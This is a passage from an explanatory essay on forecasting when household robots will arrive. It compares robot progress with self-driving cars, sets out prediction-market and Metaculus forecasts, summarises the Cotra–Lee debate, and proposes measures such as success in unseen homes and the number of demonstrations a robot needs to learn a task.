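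A driving test is therefore good evidence of breadth in a person, because people who have one physical skill nearly always have others. Some machine abilities are also correlated. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, AI models' scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated that Epoch AI can combine them into a single index. But a model can take most of those tests on a computer. When Nguyen and colleagues ranked policies on four kinds of robot, the rankings hardly agreed.

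Even in people, learning to move can be specific to one posture. In *Specificity of Learning*, the psychologist Karen Adolph (2000) put nine-month-old babies at the edge of gaps, some narrow enough to be safe and others too wide. She tested each baby both sitting, which the babies had practised for longer, and crawling, which was newer to them. The babies avoided reaching across the risky gaps when they were sitting, but tried to reach across and fell in when they were crawling.

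The babies had the same eyes, brains and bodies in both positions, so changing posture is a much smaller step than going from a car to a kitchen robot. Adolph concluded that each posture has its own control system, and that babies avoid a gap by judging how stable they are in that posture, not by applying a general rule that drops are dangerous. They have to learn to make that judgment again when they start to crawl.

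Practice within a posture can still prepare a baby for new situations. A later review, *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008), describes experienced infants adapting to unfamiliar conditions while sitting, crawling or walking, and calls this "learning to learn". Robots, too, can cope with a new arm or a new bedroom after varied practice with similar ones. We can't infer how a neural network will behave from an experiment with infants and gaps, but the experiment does weaken the intuition behind the comparison, since adults may be good at so many physical tasks largely because they have spent years practising them.

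### Does driving tell us how long the wait will be?

Driving could still help forecast timing. Holson expects household robots to repeat the long delay between the first self-driving demonstrations and a service people could buy, while Levine expects a shorter delay. The length of the driving delay depends heavily on which demonstration it is measured from. The table measures it from each demonstration to 2024, when Holson could first buy a Waymo ride, then adds the result to 2025, when Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying bedrooms in unfamiliar homes.

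| Demonstration in driving | Delay | Same delay from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987: talk showing a car driving itself on a German motorway | 37 years | 2062 |
| 2007: cars handle traffic in DARPA's staged city | 17 years | 2042 |
| 2009: Waymo's predecessor tests on public roads | 15 years | 2040 |
| 2012: Brooks rides on a highway in one of its cars | 12 years | 2037 |

The answers differ by 25 years, and the history of driving doesn't show which row tidying a bedroom belongs in. The robot often failed on its first try, which suggests an early row, but it worked in ordinary homes, which suggests a later one.

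In a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars for years, offers one explanation for the delay (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That hundredfold reduction in errors would take less than seven years if errors halved every year, but more than 13 if they halved every two years. Misjudging the rate of improvement even slightly can therefore put a forecast off by years.

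A household robot may not need to improve that much. Physical Intelligence's robots failed at 48% of attempts on Holson's tasks, and cutting that to 5% would take only three or four halvings. This supports Levine's view that robots can shorten the wait, at least for jobs where a mistake does no harm. But those robots had trained on each task. A household robot also has to handle thousands of objects and situations that nobody recorded, and we can't tell from Waymo's figures how long that will take.

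Lee's other example is harder for Levine to explain. Starship's delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that travel along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, Lee watched them deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. Even a slow, fairly harmless robot can evidently take a long time to become widespread, so safety can't account for all of the delay in driving.

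The economics also differ, because a taxi can earn fares from dozens of people a day while a household robot usually serves one home. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner who charges $175 a visit. That holds only if the robot does everything the cleaner did and doesn't need expensive repairs in that time. Tesla would struggle to promise that today because its robots have fragile hands.

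Driving is good evidence that a service can arrive ten or more years after an impressive demonstration, even with plenty of funding, but it is little help in predicting the year household robots will arrive.

### What forecasters expect

Much of the public forecasting happens on Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates, and Manifold, which runs prediction markets in play money. Their questions set very different standards. Metaculus (2024) asks when Tesla's robots will be available to US consumers, and Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is about sales for domestic tasks. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* requires that the robot cost less than $20,000 and be able to learn new tasks from video. The most relevant questions, from Metaculus (2024) and in Manifold's *Will a reliable and general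 household robot be developed*, are about a robot that is both reliable and general.

| Prediction | Site | Forecast made | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | Manifold | December 2025 | 49% |
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus | October 2025 | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) |
| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video, before 2030 | Metaculus | July 2026 | 74% |
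| Tesla robots available to US consumers | Metaculus | October 2025 | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) |
| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 3.47 million |
| Robot that changes nappies | Metaculus | October 2025 | July 2041 |

To count on Manifold, a robot somewhere in the world must:

- work in a variety of homes, coping with pets, doorways, several levels, different floors and fragile objects
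- do at least five of six chores: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, plant care and pet care
- adapt to a household's routines and instructions
- do the work at least as well as most people, in no more than five times the average human time
- fail at most 5% of the time when given full instructions, where a failure is an error that a person has to fix
- have independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes, with highly satisfied users

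The robot can cost any amount. The person who wrote the question will decide whether it qualifies.

The 49% forecast looks high given these criteria. A robot can skip only one of the six chores, so it must cook or look after pets. When Rivière and Denain reviewed cooking two months later, they found robots that could grill meat or make a sandwich, but no general-purpose robot that had made pasta or a salad. The plant-watering robots were only a little better, and one poured water on the leaves and the floor. Metaculus' users were more cautious than Manifold's. If their range covers the middle half of the forecast, as is usual on the site, they gave such a robot about a 30% chance before 2030.

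On the question about a cheap robot that learns from video, forecasters' estimate rose from about 45% in October 2025 to 74% the following July. That rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 for nine months of news, which is much more than progress in driving justifies. The 14 reasons listed on the question include progress in learning from video, cheap Chinese humanoids and a new model from Physical Intelligence, but none mentions self-driving cars. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, so the forecast depends mostly on what counts as learning a task.

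The sales forecast is ambitious too. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 22 million by the end of 2030. But Epoch AI considers the production of four-legged robots, which doubles every ten months, a more reliable guide. At that rate the total would be 1.8 million, about half the number that forecasters expect people to buy for domestic tasks alone.

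Small groups of forecasters can also give odd results. In December 2026, the 16 people who had answered a Metaculus question expected robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. The site's users had expected a reliable household robot in that same month of 2032, though building a house seems much harder than cleaning one.

All these forecasters knew that Waymo was carrying passengers, so someone who starts from one of their numbers and raises it because of driverless taxis is counting the same evidence twice.

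### Where optimists and sceptics disagree

Cotra and Lee were debating AI that could maintain and expand its own factories, mines and power plants without people, a much more distant goal than housework. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Much of their disagreement is about robots, and the same arguments apply to a robot in a kitchen.

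Cotra thinks software limits humanoids more than hardware does, as it did with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make the thousands of existing robots useful quite suddenly. There is some evidence for this view: Physical Intelligence's robots can use a key without force sensors, a task Holson had expected to need better hardware. Cotra also expects physical tasks to follow the pattern of language. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, once developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

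Lee answers that the body is a separate problem. The human hand is precise, full of touch sensors and able to heal, and a person can work for decades. Even a clever robot isn't worth buying if it needs a new elbow motor every week. After someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a possible way around the lack of human-like touch. Self-driving cars don't see as well as people in every respect, but they compensate with lidar and radar, which measure distance directly. A robot hand might similarly combine a crude pressure sensor with infrared. This would be a useful lesson from driving if it worked, though a car uses its extra sensors to avoid contact and a hand has to control what happens after it.

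Lee also expects simpler machines to compete with humanoids. A fixed arm might do 90% of a job if a person sets a box of parts beside it, and it would be cheaper and easier to repair. Roboticists who are excited about humanoids often agree. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin described a sudden improvement in humanoids at RoboCup, an international robot football competition, helped by better hardware, better algorithms and training in simulation. But he said humanoids are rarely the right solution for a practical job today. A wheeled base is stable, whereas a walking robot has to manage forces and balance while it picks something up.

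This argument is stronger for factories than for homes. A factory owner can rearrange the building around a fixed arm, but few people would rebuild their kitchen for one. A wheeled robot with two arms might be enough for most flats, and neither side's argument rules that out.

Brooks is closer to Lee. He originally predicted that dexterous hands anyone can buy would arrive no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. If he is right, a robot that meets Manifold's criteria before 2030 would have to manage with simple grippers. Cotra's case seems stronger for a robot that can do several chores in a few carefully supported homes, because a company could repair it every night. Lee's case seems stronger for a robot that millions of families can buy.

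### Forecasts that leave out physical work

People sometimes use forecasts of general AI as forecasts of robots, but several of the best known say nothing about physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that:

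- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

A system could meet this definition without handling any physical objects. It would probably speed up robotics research, so a forecaster should take it into account, but the date isn't a forecast for household robots. METR's time horizons are limited in the same way because they are measured mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

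The criteria for a popular Metaculus question on when a general AI system will be announced include assembling a detailed model car from instructions. In February 2026, the estimate was April 2033, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. Even this physical test is a narrow one for a robot, because a model kit comes with known parts and printed instructions, while a robot doing laundry has to handle unfamiliar items without instructions.

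### Evidence closer to the kitchen

Neither Cotra nor Lee listed driving among the things that would change their minds in the next two or three years. Cotra would plot the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids produced, and push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. A forecaster who wants to know when robots will be capable, rather than common, could follow three more specific measures.

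Success in unseen homes is the evidence closest to what is being forecast. The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. To be 95% confident that a robot fails no more than 5% of the time, testers would need 59 jobs in a row without a failure, or 93 jobs with only one. They should spread these jobs over many homes, since 59 successes in one kitchen are weak evidence about the next. They should also vary the mess, which none of the tests that Rivière and Denain reviewed did.

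How long a robot works before a person has to step in also matters. If a robot does three chores a day and fails at 5% of them, someone has to step in about once a week. The best result so far comes from a much easier job, folding napkins. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 in 24 hours without human intervention, and 99.4% of the folds were successful. Loki Robotics, which cleans offices and campuses, says its robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

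Remote help has to count as an intervention, or a company could report a perfect record while people did the difficult parts. The rules of another market, Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, forbid any human control. The market's creator excluded 1X's home robot, Neo, because it was mostly remote-controlled.

The number of demonstrations needed for a new task shows whether a robot is becoming more general or its developers are just recording more chores. Holson told Scientific American that a person typically operates a robot hundreds of times to teach it a task. Google DeepMind's robot succeeded 70% of the time at an easy version of lacing a shoe after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time at a messier version after 3,000. For cooking, Rivière and Denain suggest that a useful robot should need fewer than ten demonstrations to learn a recipe similar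 to ones it knows. NVIDIA reports that GR00T 2 already needs five for some new tasks, so the next step is to test whether that holds for tasks that outsiders choose.

Independent trials would make all three measures more trustworthy. In the invented example, a successful home trial had a likelihood ratio of 6 because it would rarely succeed if household robots weren't coming. Suppose instead that the company picks the homes and publishes only its best results. The probability of a reported success might then be 0.8 if the robots are coming and 0.4 if they aren't. The ratio would fall to 2, and a 20% forecast would rise only to 33%.

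*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, on the robotics blog itcanthink, recommends tournaments to keep the cost of outside testing down. Testers compare two policies at a time and combine the results into a ranking, as in chess, which takes fewer trials than testing every policy separately. RoboArena, a community project, already does this with volunteers. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough for a home. It can also be manipulated. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, on the same blog, reports that some teams volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations.

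Financial reports may provide another check. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid company, listed its shares in November 2026. In *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, Black (2026) expects Agility's quarterly reports to cover demand, safety problems, breakdowns and how the robots compare with human workers. Agility will still choose much of what it measures, but investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so these reports may be more reliable than promotional videos.
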